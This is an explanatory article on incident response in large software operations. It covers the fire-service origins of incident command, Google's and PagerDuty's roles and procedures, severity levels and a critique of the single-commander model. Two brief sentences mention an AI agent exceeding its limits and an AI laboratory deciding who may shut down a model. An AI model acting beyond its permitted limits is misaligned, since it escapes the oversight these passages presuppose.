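# Incident response roles in large-scale operations, and why responders reduce harm before they find the cause

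## What an incident is and where the three roles come from

Incident response is the organised work a company does when one of its computer systems fails. Engineers limit the damage, tell the people who depend on the system what is happening, and bring it back to normal. The work is hardest on large online services, where many teams each look after one part and nobody understands the whole. The discipline of keeping such services running is called site reliability engineering (SRE), a name it got at Google. Many of its practitioners follow a plan that they agree on before anything breaks. Under this plan, one person commands the response, one leads the technical work and one handles communication. The team reduces the harm before it looks for the full cause.

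### Incidents, mitigation and root cause

Companies define "incident" differently. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto, Walcer and Yang, 2022) notes that ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, counts any unplanned interruption as an incident, so a single ticket or bug can qualify. Google counts a problem as an incident only when it is too big for one person to handle alone and needs an immediate, organised response. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, defines two terms in its *Incident Response Training Course* (2018). An incident is any unplanned disruption that affects customers' use of the product, so even a typo technically qualifies, and a "major incident" is one that requires several teams to coordinate.

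In site reliability engineering, "incident" usually means an event serious enough to need a coordinated response by several people or teams. Command roles only make sense for events of this kind. Fire services use a similar definition. The National Fire Protection Association's version, which appears in O'Reilly's *Evaluating the Incident Response PROCESS*, covers any occurrence that requires emergency personnel to act to prevent or minimise loss. Both definitions depend on the response an event requires rather than on what broke.

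Monitoring software sends an alert when a measurement looks wrong, but most alerts never lead to an incident. An incident can also begin without an alert, for instance when a security team suspects that someone has broken into the system. An outage is not an incident if the company planned it for maintenance and told its users, because nobody needs to respond.

Mitigation is an action that reduces or stops the harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Resolution is the point at which engineers have repaired the fault and the system is back to normal. The root cause is the fault, or combination of faults, that they must fix to keep the incident from recurring. Sachto and colleagues explain the difference with a leaking roof. The householder puts a bucket under the drip before looking for the hole. The bucket is the mitigation, and the faulty roofing is the root cause. The rain is the trigger,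 the event that made the weak roof leak. A householder who mistakes the rain for the root cause will think the problem is solved when the rain stops, even though the roof is still faulty.

An incident may not have a single cause. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to major outages in which no single component fails. The repair then has to address how the components work together.

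Engineers also use these words more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's SRE workbook, "resolving" an incident can mean mitigating its impact, restoring the service, or both. Similarly, Sachto and colleagues measure "time to repair", a standard metric, only until customers no longer feel the impact. If engineers end the impact by shifting traffic to another region, the repair counts as finished, though the original region may still be broken.

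Managing the incident is a separate job from all of this. Google defines it as coordinating the responding teams efficiently and keeping information moving among the responders and to everyone with an interest in the outcome. Sachto and colleagues recommend that a company spend no more than three days in incident mode, because the work exhausts people, and that it close the incident once it has dealt with the short-term impact. Correcting the underlying conditions may take months or even years, and that work continues at an ordinary pace after the emergency roles end.

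### One failure, handled twice

In a small outage, the same engineer can do both jobs. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in the first edition of Google's SRE book, uses an invented example to show what happens when one engineer tries to do both in a large outage. Stribblehill (2015), a Google engineer, published an earlier version of the example in the magazine *;login:*.

Mary is on call, meaning it is her turn to answer alerts. At 2 p.m. on a Thursday she learns that one of her service's five datacenters has stopped serving traffic. A second stops a few minutes later, then a third. The remaining two cannot carry the load, and soon the service answers no requests. Mary reads through thousands of lines of logs, suspects a recently updated module, and returns the servers to the previous release, but this does not help. She calls Josephine, who wrote most of the code and for whom it is 3:30 a.m.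 Two colleagues, Sabrina and Robin, start poking around the system from their own terminals. Vice presidents keep asking Mary when the service will be back and how this could have happened, and they offer technical suggestions that are irrelevant but hard to refute.

The last two datacenters then fail completely. Mary does not know that Josephine has called another engineer, Malcolm, who is certain he can improve the performance of the remaining servers by changing how they assign work to their processors. He makes the change directly on the live system, and the servers restart with it and crash.

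Everyone in the story was doing their job as they saw it, and Google traces the collapse to three hazards. The first is a sharp focus on the technical problem. Mary was so busy making changes that she could not think more broadly about how to reduce the harm. The second is poor communication. Nobody knew what anybody else was doing, which left executives angry, customers frustrated and willing engineers idle. The third is freelancing, which means changing the system without coordinating with the people in charge of it. Malcolm meant well, but he did not consult even Mary, who was nominally leading the troubleshooting.

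The retelling begins with the same alerts. When the second datacenter fails, Mary asks Sabrina to take command. Sabrina gets a quick summary from Mary, emails it to a prearranged mailing list, and asks how badly users are affected. Mary answers that they are not affected yet, and Sabrina records this in a shared document. After the third alert, Sabrina updates the email thread, which keeps the vice presidents informed without drawing them into the details, and asks a communications representative to start drafting a message to users. She checks with Mary before bringing in Josephine. By then Robin has volunteered too, and Sabrina tells both of them to put Mary's tasks first and to keep Mary informed of anything else they do.

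As before, Mary tries the previous release and it fails. This time Robin reports the failure in the team's chat channel and Sabrina copies it into the document, so nobody needs to try it again. At 5 p.m. Sabrina starts looking for replacement staff, and after a short phone conference at 5:45 the group hands over to a sister office at 6. When Mary comes in the next morning, her colleagues at that office have mitigated the problem, closed the incident and begun the postmortem, a written review of the incident.

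Sabrina contributes no technical insight, and her team goes home without having fixed anything. She keeps the executives away from Mary, writes down what people have learned, and prevents changes like Malcolm's. Malcolm does not appear in this version. The comparison is weak evidence because Google wrote both endings and never mentions which action stopped the failure. Google claims that planning its incident management and using it regularly reduced its mean time to recovery, but the chapter gives no figures. The story is better read as a description of the hazards, which firefighters knew about long before software engineers did.

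### From wildfires to software companies

Between September 22 and October 4, 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. Chase (1980) judged in *FIRESCOPE* that the federal, state and local fire services had cooperated well. But they had no central source of up-to-date information, so they struggled to decide which fire should get scarce crews and engines. Radio traffic was heavy and spread over many frequencies, and the agencies differed in their terminology and in how they organised command of a fire crew. The US Forest Service adds that too many people reported to one supervisor and that lines of authority were unclear. It thinks the worst problem was probably that nobody had stated clear objectives.

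The Incident Command System (ICS) came out of the effort to correct this. Congress took up the problem in 1971 and funded research. In 1972, the Forest Service and its partner agencies in California started a joint programme called FIRESCOPE, and they approved its charter in March 1973. Within the programme, ICS covered command at the fire itself, and a companion system allocated resources among several fires at once.

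Google's workbook says that firefighters established ICS in 1968, but that date is wrong. Chase, who was assistant manager of the research programme, describes ICS as a product of work that the 1970 fires prompted. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, an official California timeline, starts with those fires. Stambler and Barbera, in *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems*, likewise place the initial development in the Forest Service's programme of the 1970s and 1980s. According to the unofficial *History of ICS*, the designers first discussed the concept in 1972 and called it the Field Command Operations System until June 1974. Fire chiefs may well have talked about a common command structure before 1970, but ICS did not yet exist.

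Some of the hierarchy is older than either date. After the Second World War, returning veterans developed a scheme called the Large Fire Organization, in which a Fire Boss supervised a Plans Chief and a Line Boss, who ran the firefighting. The FIRESCOPE designers kept what had worked, and by 1974 their chart placed a command function over planning, logistics, finance, and suppression and rescue. They later renamed suppression and rescue "operations" so that the system would suit floods and chemical spills as well as fires.

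The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, and the Pacoima fire of 1978 was the first large incident officially managed under ICS. California's forestry department and the other partner agencies formally adopted it in 1980. In 2004 the federal government made ICS part of its national system for managing emergencies.

Software companies borrowed the structure because their problem looked similar. Skilled people from different teams had to work together at short notice, without a shared way of doing it. Google calls its adaptation Incident Management at Google (IMAG). PagerDuty also started from ICS, looked at several other countries' systems, and heavily modified the result, reasoning that a company can streamline the procedure when no lives are at stake.

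### The hierarchy and its three aims

IMAG has three main roles: an incident commander, and an operations lead and a communications lead who both report to the commander. The incident commander directs the response and holds every role they have not yet delegated. The operations lead directs the technical work, and only their team changes the system during the incident. The communications lead issues updates and takes questions from everyone outside the technical work.

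Each role addresses one of the hazards in Mary's story. A commander who does no repair work can follow the wider situation, and a communications lead takes the vice presidents' calls. Only the operations team may change the system, which rules out what Malcolm did. In the managed version, Sabrina is the commander and Mary is in effect the operations lead. Sabrina also writes the internal updates, since she has delegated only the message to users.

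The first SRE book has a fourth role, planning, which supports operations by handling longer-term work. The planning lead files bug reports, arranges handovers, orders dinner, and records every way the responders have changed the system from its normal state so that they can undo the changes afterwards. Under ICS, feeding the crews would be the job of logistics, which has no separate lead in Google's scheme. The workbook no longer counts planning among the main roles, but the tasks remain, and under IMAG's rule the commander is responsible for any that nobody else has taken on.

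Google calls the aims of this arrangement the "three Cs": responders should coordinate their effort, communicate (among themselves, within the organisation and with the outside world), and keep control of the response. In Google's experience, when a response goes badly, the fault usually lies in one of these areas. The aims do not match the roles one to one, because the commander is responsible for all three aims and the leads take over parts of the work.

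The hierarchy is temporary and does not copy the company's organisation chart. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues explain in *Incident Management Guide* that Google assigns the roles by knowledge and by the needs of the incident, whatever the usual reporting lines. The hierarchy can also grow or shrink, since either lead may build up a team and, in a minor incident, the commander can take back the communications role. In ICS too, according to Chase, commanders activate each function only when, and only as far as, the incident requires it.

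PagerDuty divides the work a little differently. Its commander may have a deputy, a scribe who keeps the record and a liaison who deals with customers, while specialists in each affected service propose and carry out the repairs. PagerDuty did not start with all of these roles and does not fill them all in every incident. It advises a company starting out to find engineers who can solve the problem, and then a commander before any of the other roles.

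## Before and at the start: rosters, criteria for declaring an incident, and drills

A company can fill these roles in the middle of the night only if it has already decided who is on duty, how to reach them and where they will meet. It also needs a rule for when to declare an incident, because nobody takes up a role until someone declares one.

### Rosters, contacts and channels

Most companies keep an on-call roster for engineers, but the other incident roles also need to be covered. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* describes a separate schedule for incident commanders, with a "shadow" schedule for trainees. The engineer on call for each affected service acts as its expert, and any member of the customer support team can deal with customers. The scribe needs no roster because the commander picks someone for the role when the call starts.

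Responders also need to know which team owns which system. In the Google podcast *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, the head of the company's incident management programme warns that working out who is responsible can take hours and sometimes days. Google therefore has some engineers on call for a single component, such as video advertising, and others for a whole product area, such as all of advertising. The second group handles failures that fall between components. According to Crume and colleagues, responders can also activate Google's standing Incident Response Teams in a major incident to identify and contact the right people and to coordinate several teams at once.

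A roster with only one person on call can fail if that person is unreachable. In another podcast, Google's *Incident Response with Sarah Butt and Vrai Stacey*, Stacey describes being on call for the network that connects Google's internal systems to the internet. He had three minutes to get from an alert to a keyboard, so when his team moved into a London building with poor phone coverage and Wi-Fi, he had to find his backup before he could go to the bathroom. At Salesforce, where Butt works, the system alerts a primary and a deputy for every incident. She concedes that this is expensive and suggests that teams with similar systems share a roster.

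The company needs a contact list for everyone who is not on a roster. Google recommends that teams also write two or three message templates in advance, since nobody wants to compose a public announcement under extreme stress. Engineers should also build repair tools, such as rollbacks, before they need them.

The responders must also agree on a channel, which should not depend on the system they may have to repair. Nolan (2022), in *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22*, recalls commanding the response to an outage of Slack, the workplace chat service, while unable to connect to Slack. Stacey's team at Google used IRC, an old, very simple chat system, because the company's newer chat tool ran on the network they looked after. The engineers who run Google Docs keep their incident documents in Google Sites, which protects them if Docs fails, but not if the fault lies in something the two products share.

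### Severity levels

Most companies rank incidents by severity so that responders do not have to invent a response each time. The scale below is shortened from PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*.

| Level | What qualifies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | A critical failure affecting a large number of customers, or a security hole that exposes customer data | Call a commander, tell internal stakeholders and notify the public |
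| SEV-2 | A critical failure affecting many customers' ability to use the product | Major incident response |
| SEV-3 | A minor problem for customers, or a service with no spare capacity left if one more machine fails | Urgent alert to the team that owns the service |
| SEV-4 | A fault that does not stop customers using the product, such as one failed machine | Low-urgency alert to the owning team |
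| SEV-5 | A cosmetic flaw or minor bug | A ticket |

Incidents rated SEV-2 or more serious automatically get the full response. A SEV-3 can get it too if several teams need to coordinate. If responders cannot decide between two levels, they choose the more serious one and debate the choice in the postmortem. Responders may also take more risk at more serious levels, because a risky repair is easier to justify when the harm is already severe.

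Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* defines only three severity levels and counts the top two as major incidents. It rates a service that is down for some customers as a SEV-2, while PagerDuty may rate a partial failure that affects a minority of customers as a SEV-3. Severity numbers therefore mean little outside the company that uses them. PagerDuty advises companies to base their own definitions on measurements, such as the percentage of users affected. A scale based on customer impact also needs separate triggers for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its limits without affecting any customer.

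### When to declare an incident

Google's first SRE book has a simpler rule. Google treats an event as an incident if any one of these is true:

- the engineers need a second team to help fix the problem
- customers can see the outage
- an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved the problem

An engineer can answer all three questions without knowing the cause. The one-hour limit helps because a person absorbed in a problem tends to feel close to solving it.

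A fault in the Google Home smart speaker shows what can happen when nobody applies such a rule. In May 2017 a new software release made the speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than expected, exceeding a limit on the servers. On May 22 the developer on call noticed the extra requests and stopped the release. The team blamed a different bug, temporarily raised the limit and resumed the release. On May 31 customers began reporting that their speakers answered commands with an error message. The speaker and server developers misunderstood each other, and the release reached every device on Saturday, June 3. Half of users' requests failed that weekend, until a manager raised the limit again on Sunday afternoon.

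Nobody declared an incident, although customers could see the problem by May 31 and the team had not solved it in over a week. Google believes an early declaration would have prevented the misunderstanding and led to the cause sooner. That is plausible, but Google also says the team should have held back the release until it understood the fault, which the team could have done without declaring an incident.

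Engineers often know when they should declare an incident and still hesitate. Great Circle's *When to declare an incident* (2026) reports that staff at one company thought they were declaring only 75–80% of their real incidents. Brent Chapman, whose consulting firm is Great Circle and who helped create Google's version of the command system, argues that clearer criteria do not help much because the problem is incentives. Declaring an incident pulls colleagues away from their work, triggers compulsory reviews, raises a count that executives want to reduce, and earns no credit toward promotion.

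He argues for declaring early because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a few people's time, whereas a late declaration prolongs the harm to customers and may let the fault spread. Google gives the same advice, also without figures to support it.

The argument is strong for any single event but weaker for a company that declares incidents all the time. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* describes managers who declare an incident to jump another team's queue, and engineers who do it to get around a freeze on new releases. Each one takes people off planned work, and responders gradually stop treating incidents as urgent. Google's programme head calls incident response "human-expensive" and wants companies to do as little of it as possible, mainly by preventing failures.

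Requiring a manager's approval would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real emergencies. Chapman's solution is to separate reporting a problem from declaring an incident. A person who calls an emergency number only describes what they see, and a trained dispatcher decides what to send. Similarly, anyone in the company should be able to report a worry quickly, and an on-call commander should decide whether it is an incident. Chapman introduced such a system when he ran incident management at Slack and counts it among the most effective things the company did. It seems better than requiring a manager's approval, since it keeps reporting easy without calling out a full team for every suspicion.

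A company that makes these changes should expect its number of declared incidents to rise. According to Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026), the count measures how willing people are to declare incidents, not how healthy the system is. Executives who set a target to reduce the count will probably get fewer declarations but the same number of failures.

### Who takes command

At Google, the person who declares an incident usually becomes its commander and can then pass the role to someone else. This needs no extra staff and puts someone in command from the start. It suits small incidents at any company, and small companies, where the engineer on call probably knows everyone involved. However, the engineer on call may have little experience of command. In one outage of a Google cloud service, the first commander did not organise the responders, and several of them investigated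 separately. A more experienced colleague took over and set up a formal structure about two hours after the first alert. This weakness is less of a problem for Google than for most companies because it trains its engineers in a common procedure and has the Incident Response Teams to support them.

PagerDuty began with one permanent commander for the whole company. According to its account in Google's workbook, the process changed as the company grew to more than 400 employees and dozens of engineering teams. The account gives no reason for the change, but one person cannot be on duty all the time. By 2019 the company had a rota of 14 trained commanders, including engineers, engineering managers and product managers (Tyack, 2019, *Why Your Engineering Teams Need Incident Commanders*). A new commander attends four training sessions, works with an experienced partner, practises in drills, and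 follows real incidents for about a month before taking charge of one.

Commanders do not carry out repairs, so a company can recruit them widely. PagerDuty has had a commander who was a scrum master (someone who helps a software team organise its work) rather than an engineer. GitLab's *Incident Manager On Call onboarding* describes a rota drawn from all of the company's engineering staff, which keeps the burden on each person small. Senior executives are a poor choice. Great Circle's *When The Boss should not be The Boss* (2022) points out that they travel, have overfull diaries, and often attend the same meetings, so several become unavailable at once.

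A rota still needs a fair number of people. PagerDuty requires every deputy to be a trained commander, so both roles draw on the same pool. If that pool had 14 people and a commander and deputy served together for a week at a time, each person would be on duty one week in seven. Slack planned to pass command between San Francisco, Melbourne and Dublin so that people could work in daylight, but Chapman (2021) notes that the Melbourne and Dublin teams were small. A company with dozens of engineering teams can staff a rota like this, but ten engineers are probably too few.

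Salesforce has gone back to permanent specialists, but with a team of them. This makes sense for a very large company, which has enough incidents to keep specialists busy and in practice, and can afford to have two on duty at all times. PagerDuty's experience is evidence against relying on a single specialist, but not against having a team.

### PagerDuty's clock-drift incident

On October 6, 2017, PagerDuty had a failure that lasted more than ten hours. Its NTP servers, which keep the clocks on its other computers in sync, had begun to drift. An engineer from the SRE team got the first alert at 7:53 p.m., checked that the automatic repairs had run, and followed the written instructions for this kind of fault. At 8:20 a software team got an alert about its own clocks and joined the effort. A second software team got one at 9:17, and its engineer joined the chat channel where the others were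 working.

The SRE declared a major incident at 9:49 p.m. By 9:55 the commander had assembled customer support and the on-call engineer for every service that relied on the clock servers. The written instructions had not worked, so the team tried other repairs one at a time. At 5:33 a.m. an engineer changed the configuration of the clock servers. At 6:13 the commander confirmed with each team that its service had recovered, then closed the incident.

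By Google's rule, PagerDuty should have declared an incident at 8:20, when another team became involved, but it waited another 89 minutes. The delay weakened coordination somewhat. The second software team learned of the problem from its own alert, almost an hour after the first, although a commander could have brought that team in at 8:20. The delay may also have tired people out. PagerDuty replaced its engineers and commander every four hours, but if it counted from 9:55, the engineer who took the first alert worked for about six hours before anyone relieved them.

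The failure had very little effect on customers from beginning to end. The early work was not wasted, since the SRE engineer had recorded it in the team's chat channel. After the declaration, the full team still needed more than seven and a half hours to find the change that worked. Declaring at 8:20 would probably have brought the repair forward by at most an hour and a half, because the hard part was the diagnosis. A faster start would have helped more if the fault had been spreading to customers.

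The four-hour shifts gave people rest and brought in new ideas. PagerDuty could run them only because it had a second commander and other engineers who knew the affected services. The roster also has to cover the day after a long night. Great Circle suggests making the backup engineer the primary for the next 12 to 24 hours, so that an exhausted person is not the first to answer the next alert.

### Drills

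People forget a procedure they rarely use. Google suggests using the incident roles for planned changes that involve several teams or time zones, so that engineers already know them when something breaks. Companies also hold drills, which differ in what they train.

Google's largest drill is Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), which its site reliability engineers founded in 2006. For several days each year, Google deliberately breaks its own live systems and keeps key experts and managers from helping. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters in California. Google shut down a data centre and disconnected the main campus. Offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work, but the system for redirecting alerts to them depended on another system that was down. At a data centre running on generators, staff needed diesel and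 did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

An exercise of this size trains the whole company and exposes dependencies that no single team would notice. But it takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google limits the risk by having experts review each test, requiring a plan to undo it, and exempting services it already knows would fail.

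Wheel of Misfortune is a drill that trains individual engineers without putting a live system at risk. Colleagues act out a past outage, and an engineer works through how to respond. Crume and colleagues recommend it for less experienced staff, who can make mistakes safely and learn where to find the written instructions.

PagerDuty's Failure Friday trains a team to work together under a commander. Engineers introduce controlled faults into the live system, and since March 2015 new commanders have trained by running the sessions as they would a real incident. Participants feel less pressure than in a real incident because they know the fault is deliberate. To add pressure, PagerDuty has its staff play *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a video game in which players must cooperate to defuse a bomb before time runs out. *There's No Such Thing as a Free Lunch* describes an exercise at Slack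 that takes fewer resources. Staff come to a training session expecting lunch and then have to obtain it themselves, using the full incident procedure.

Drills find weaknesses. PagerDuty's *Failure Fridays* (2017) reports that in four years the company held 121 sessions, introduced 644 faults and opened more than 200 tickets for problems it found. Only three of the faults led to a public postmortem, so the practice was fairly safe. According to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, Google engineers once thought some DiRT tests too dangerous to run, but teams fixed so many of the underlying weaknesses that those tests now run automatically.

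There is much less evidence that drills make people respond faster. Google claims that preparation can save minutes or hours, but neither it nor PagerDuty compares response times before and after training, or between teams that practised and teams that did not. The closest thing to a measurement is Krishnan's report that in the first DiRT exercise, exactly one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people did, and found that the line could hold only 40.

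## The incident commander: taking charge, delegating and handing over

Once the responders have joined a call, one of them has to take charge. PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a training guide for the role, describes the job as keeping the incident moving towards resolution. The commander listens, decides and hands out work, but does not check graphs, read logs or repair anything. PagerDuty asks candidates to communicate well, to know roughly how its services interact, and to have taken part in or watched at least two major incidents. They do not need deep technical knowledge, and even an intern can qualify.

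### The procedure

The commander first gives their name and says they are the incident commander. PagerDuty wants them to use the full title because newcomers may not know what "IC" means. If nobody seems to be in charge, any trained commander on the call asks whether there is an incident commander, waits for a reply, and takes the role if nobody answers.

Next, the commander quickly assesses the impact. They ask the experts what is wrong, whether it affects several services, whether it is getting worse, and what could happen next and how likely that is. The harm continues during this conversation, so the commander asks only for enough information to choose an action.

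The commander then assigns the operations and communications roles. The commander gives each task to a named person, sets a time limit, and has that person confirm that they have understood. In PagerDuty's example, the commander asks Bob to investigate slow web servers and promises to come back to him in three minutes. If the commander asks whether "someone" could look at the servers, nobody may do it, because each person expects another to volunteer.

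The time limit also sets the time of the next review, so Bob can work undisturbed until then. Louis (2020), in *The Maestros of Incident Response*, recommends asking everyone at regular intervals what they are doing, which catches duplicated work, but warns that asking distracts the people working on the problem.

The commander asks the experts what actions are possible and how risky each one is, then picks one and asks whether anyone strongly objects. PagerDuty prefers this to asking whether everyone agrees, which makes some people talk over each other while others stay silent. Asking for objections also makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they knew the plan would fail. Silence is only weak evidence of agreement, though, since a junior engineer may not want to delay a plan everyone is waiting to start.

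The commander's decision is final, although new information can change the plan. PagerDuty considers a wrong decision better than none and tells commanders who have only bad options to pick one and proceed. When the commander asks about risk, the experts can point out that an action could do more damage than the fault.

The commander uses quiet moments during the incident to summarise what the team believes is wrong, who owes an answer and when, and when the next public update is due. New people keep joining the call, and according to O'Reilly's *Scaling the Incident Response*, a commander may leave a newcomer waiting to avoid interrupting an important conversation.

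In the last step, the commander asks each person whether they have finished, gives more time to those who need it, and checks whether the action worked. If the problem persists, the commander asks again what is wrong and repeats the steps. PagerDuty expects the commander to have a backup plan ready by then.

This procedure works only if people accept the commander's authority. At PagerDuty, the commander outranks everyone else on the call, whatever their usual position, and may remove anyone who disrupts it, including the chief executive. If an executive tries to overrule a decision, the commander asks whether they wish to take command. The executive must then take over the whole job, stop interrupting or leave. If an executive asks for a list of affected customers, the commander replies that the team can either produce the list or fix the incident. A company has to grant this authority before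 an incident, and an AI laboratory would also have to decide in advance who may shut down a model.

### The incident document

Google considers keeping a live incident document the commander's most important responsibility, although the communications lead may do much of the writing. Several people should be able to edit it at once. It can be messy as long as it is usable, and the most important information should be at the top. Google suggests starting the document as soon as three or more people are working on an incident, so that they share a list of working theories and ruled-out causes.

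Google's *Example Incident State Document* is fully filled in for an invented incident. A search service for Shakespeare's works is collapsing because people are searching for a newly discovered sonnet that is missing from its index.

| Part of the document | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Summary | One sentence on the failure and its cause, which the communications lead keeps up to date |
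| Status and command post | "Active", an incident number, and the chat channel where the responders are working |
| Command hierarchy | The holder of each role, and a line for the next commander |
| Detailed status | The time of the last update, with an instruction to update at least every four hours |
| Exit criteria | The sonnet is in the index, and the service has met its targets for availability and speed for at least 30 minutes |
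| To-do list | Tasks marked as done or still to do, with bug numbers |
| Timeline | Each action with its time and a name, most recent first |

The exit criteria define in advance what must be true before the commander can close the incident. Without them, tired responders may stop at the first sign of improvement. In the example, the service must stay healthy for half an hour, so a brief recovery is not enough to close the incident.

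The document also helps people who join late, who would otherwise have to scroll through hundreds of chat messages to find out which theories responders are still considering. However, Hochstein writes in *Dear researchers*, from his experience as a reliability engineer, that newcomers may be unable to tell which parts of a Google Doc are current. The time of the last update and the newest-first timeline help, but only while someone maintains them.

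### Combining and splitting roles

In the Shakespeare example, one person is commander, planning lead and communications lead, and has delegated only operations. This is a sensible first split because technical work is the hardest to combine with command.

Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* explains that the tech lead, its name for the operations lead, has to concentrate entirely on the fault, while the commander has to keep shifting attention from it to recruit people, inform the rest of the company and consider what might happen next. Someone doing both jobs tends to get stuck in one for many minutes and neglect the other. The article's author, an experienced commander, admits to having made this mistake several times and regretted it each time.

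The first engineer to respond usually makes a better operations lead than commander. By the time they declare an incident, they have opened the relevant dashboards and tested a few theories. If they take command, someone else has to build up that understanding from nothing. At Google, however, the person who declares the incident normally becomes commander, though they may recruit another commander and take over operations. This seems to have happened in the Shakespeare example. The engineer who recorded the first alerts also declared the incident, and by the document's last update 27 minutes later, that engineer was the operations lead and a colleague was in command.

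Great Circle reports that many incidents need only a commander and a tech lead. Often the tech lead fixes the problem while the commander is still calling for help, and the commander can then cancel the request. In a larger incident, the commander should hand over communications once updates and questions start to take time away from decisions. PagerDuty's deputy usually also acts as the scribe, though this may not be possible in larger incidents.

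The commander can also divide the technical work among sub-teams. In PagerDuty's procedure, the commander names a leader for each sub-team and gives that person a specific question and a deadline, such as 20 minutes. The leader chooses the members, and the sub-team gets its own chat room and phone line. Only the leader reports back, so the commander deals with one person instead of the whole sub-team. Once the team knows the cause, the commander reads out the names of those who need to stay and lets the others leave.

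Separate incidents get separate commanders. According to Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026), when Slack employed a few thousand engineers, it often had half a dozen incidents open on an ordinary weekday. Each had its own commander, responders and channel. If two incidents needed the same people, the commanders could usually settle it between themselves, for example by giving priority to the more severe incident.

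### Handing over command

A commander should hand over when they are too tired to continue, when a personal emergency calls them away, or when the incident has changed and needs someone with different skills. The last of these happened in the Google cloud outage, when a more experienced colleague took over. PagerDuty encourages handovers and tells commanders not to see them as failure. It also warns that command does not change just because a more qualified person arrives.

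The danger in a handover is that the team ends up with two commanders or none. Google and PagerDuty have similar procedures for preventing this:

1. The outgoing commander contacts the successor away from the main discussion and explains the current situation. If the two are in different places, they do this by phone or video.
2. The outgoing commander says explicitly that the other person is now the incident commander, and stays on the line until that person firmly confirms it.
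3. The outgoing commander tells everyone working on the incident who has taken over.
4. The new commander announces their name and role, just as they would at the start of an incident.

Without spoken confirmation, the outgoing commander may think they have handed over command while the other person thinks they have only received an update. Announcing the handover to the team reduces the risk that responders keep reporting to someone who has gone home.

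### The storage incident of 2015

An incident at Google shows what a commander does when written procedures cover only part of the work. In mid-2015, lightning struck the grid supplying one of the company's Belgian datacenters four times within two minutes. Batteries were supposed to supply power for the few minutes the backup generators needed to start. The servers' batteries did, but the disks sat in separate trays with their own batteries, which failed to take over at the third and fourth strikes because the strikes came too close together. The servers stayed on but could not reach the disks that had lost power.

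Many of Google's cloud customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share Google's physical ones. Some of these machines began to fail when reading from or writing to disk. The engineer on call for the storage service became commander when the team declared a major incident, and kept the role because the storage team had the clearest view of the effect on customers.

The commander had three tasks to delegate. The first was to move the datacenter safely from generator power back to the grid. The datacenter's on-call engineer knew how to do this and sent the commander regular reports. The second was to restart the affected computers that were not running any customer's virtual machines. The storage team had a written procedure for this, and one of its members started work.

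The third task was harder. Some computers had lost their disks but were still running customers' virtual machines. Restarting the computers would have shut down those virtual machines, so the engineers had to move them elsewhere first. The storage team and the team that ran the virtual machines had to work together on this, and neither had a procedure for it.

The commander gave one member of the operations team the sole job of coordinating the two groups. The two familiar tasks needed little of the commander's attention, which left time to follow this unfamiliar one closely. The commander realised that the engineers would need new software tools to move the machines, and brought in more people to write them.

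Google credits the early declaration and clear leadership for the good outcome. The division of work looks sensible, but Google does not say how long the recovery took or how long it would have taken otherwise. It reports losing only 0.000001% of the data from running machines. That figure is little evidence of the commander's effect, because the lost data consisted of writes that were still waiting when the power failed, and no later decision could have saved them.

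### The case against a single commander

Laura Maguire, who studied software outages at Ohio State University, argues that a commander can slow down the response. Her 2019 article in ACM Queue opens with an outage in which five engineers were checking logs within a minute of the first user's report. In less than seven minutes, the responders had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. By the tenth minute, ten people were involved and had contacted the support teams of three other services.

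At that speed, Maguire argues, the commander becomes a bottleneck. They need detailed, current knowledge of the failure to direct people usefully, but acquiring it leaves less time for directing. Both tasks demand more as an incident becomes faster and stranger, so the role works worst in the incidents that seem to need it most. Maguire accepts that a commander may be suitable when events move slowly, few people are involved or the outcome is fairly predictable.

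Maguire adds that coordination always takes effort, which companies tend to overlook because experts make it look easy. Before an extra engineer can help, someone has to work out which skills are missing, find and contact a person who has them, wait for an answer, arrange access and explain what has happened. Newcomers who ask for a briefing interrupt the people doing the diagnosis. Experts often respond by moving to a private channel where they can think. Postmortems tend to describe these side channels as a breach of procedure, and companies then try to prevent them. Maguire considers them a sensible adaptation and thinks companies should support them while keeping everyone else informed of the experts' progress.

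In *How Many Is Too Much?*, the slides for a talk on the same research, Maguire tells engineers that they will probably want to rethink the need for a commander. Her alternative is for experienced people to adjust how they work together as the incident changes, which USENIX's *The Secret Lives of SREs* calls "adaptive choreography".

Maguire's observations are good evidence that side channels form and that briefings take up time, but weaker evidence that teams would do better without a commander. One of her examples of good coordination is NASA's mission control during the space shuttle programme, where off-duty staff could listen in and catch up without disturbing anyone. But mission control has a flight director, so the example shows that people can coordinate freely under a leader. PagerDuty uses one flight director, Gene Kranz as the film *Apollo 13* portrays him, as a model for its commanders.

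Practitioners have also tried to remove the bottleneck without removing the role. Great Circle separates the commander from the tech lead, so the commander no longer needs to follow every technical detail. PagerDuty's sub-teams resemble Maguire's side channels, except that each has a leader who reports back. Google argues that a shared procedure shortens briefings, since a newcomer who sees someone's role already knows what that person does. *How to Become a Master at Incident Command*, by Blameless, which sells incident software, describes the commander as a central point of coordination that helps a team adapt, and denies that the role is about command and control.

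These replies are persuasive for incidents that last hours, but less so for the first ten minutes, when experts can open a side channel faster than a commander can set up a sub-team. A reasonable compromise is to let experts investigate without asking permission but require every change to the system to go through the operations lead. Two people reading the same logs waste a little time, but an uncoordinated change can bring down the servers that still work, as Malcolm's did in Google's fictional outage.

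### What disaster research has found

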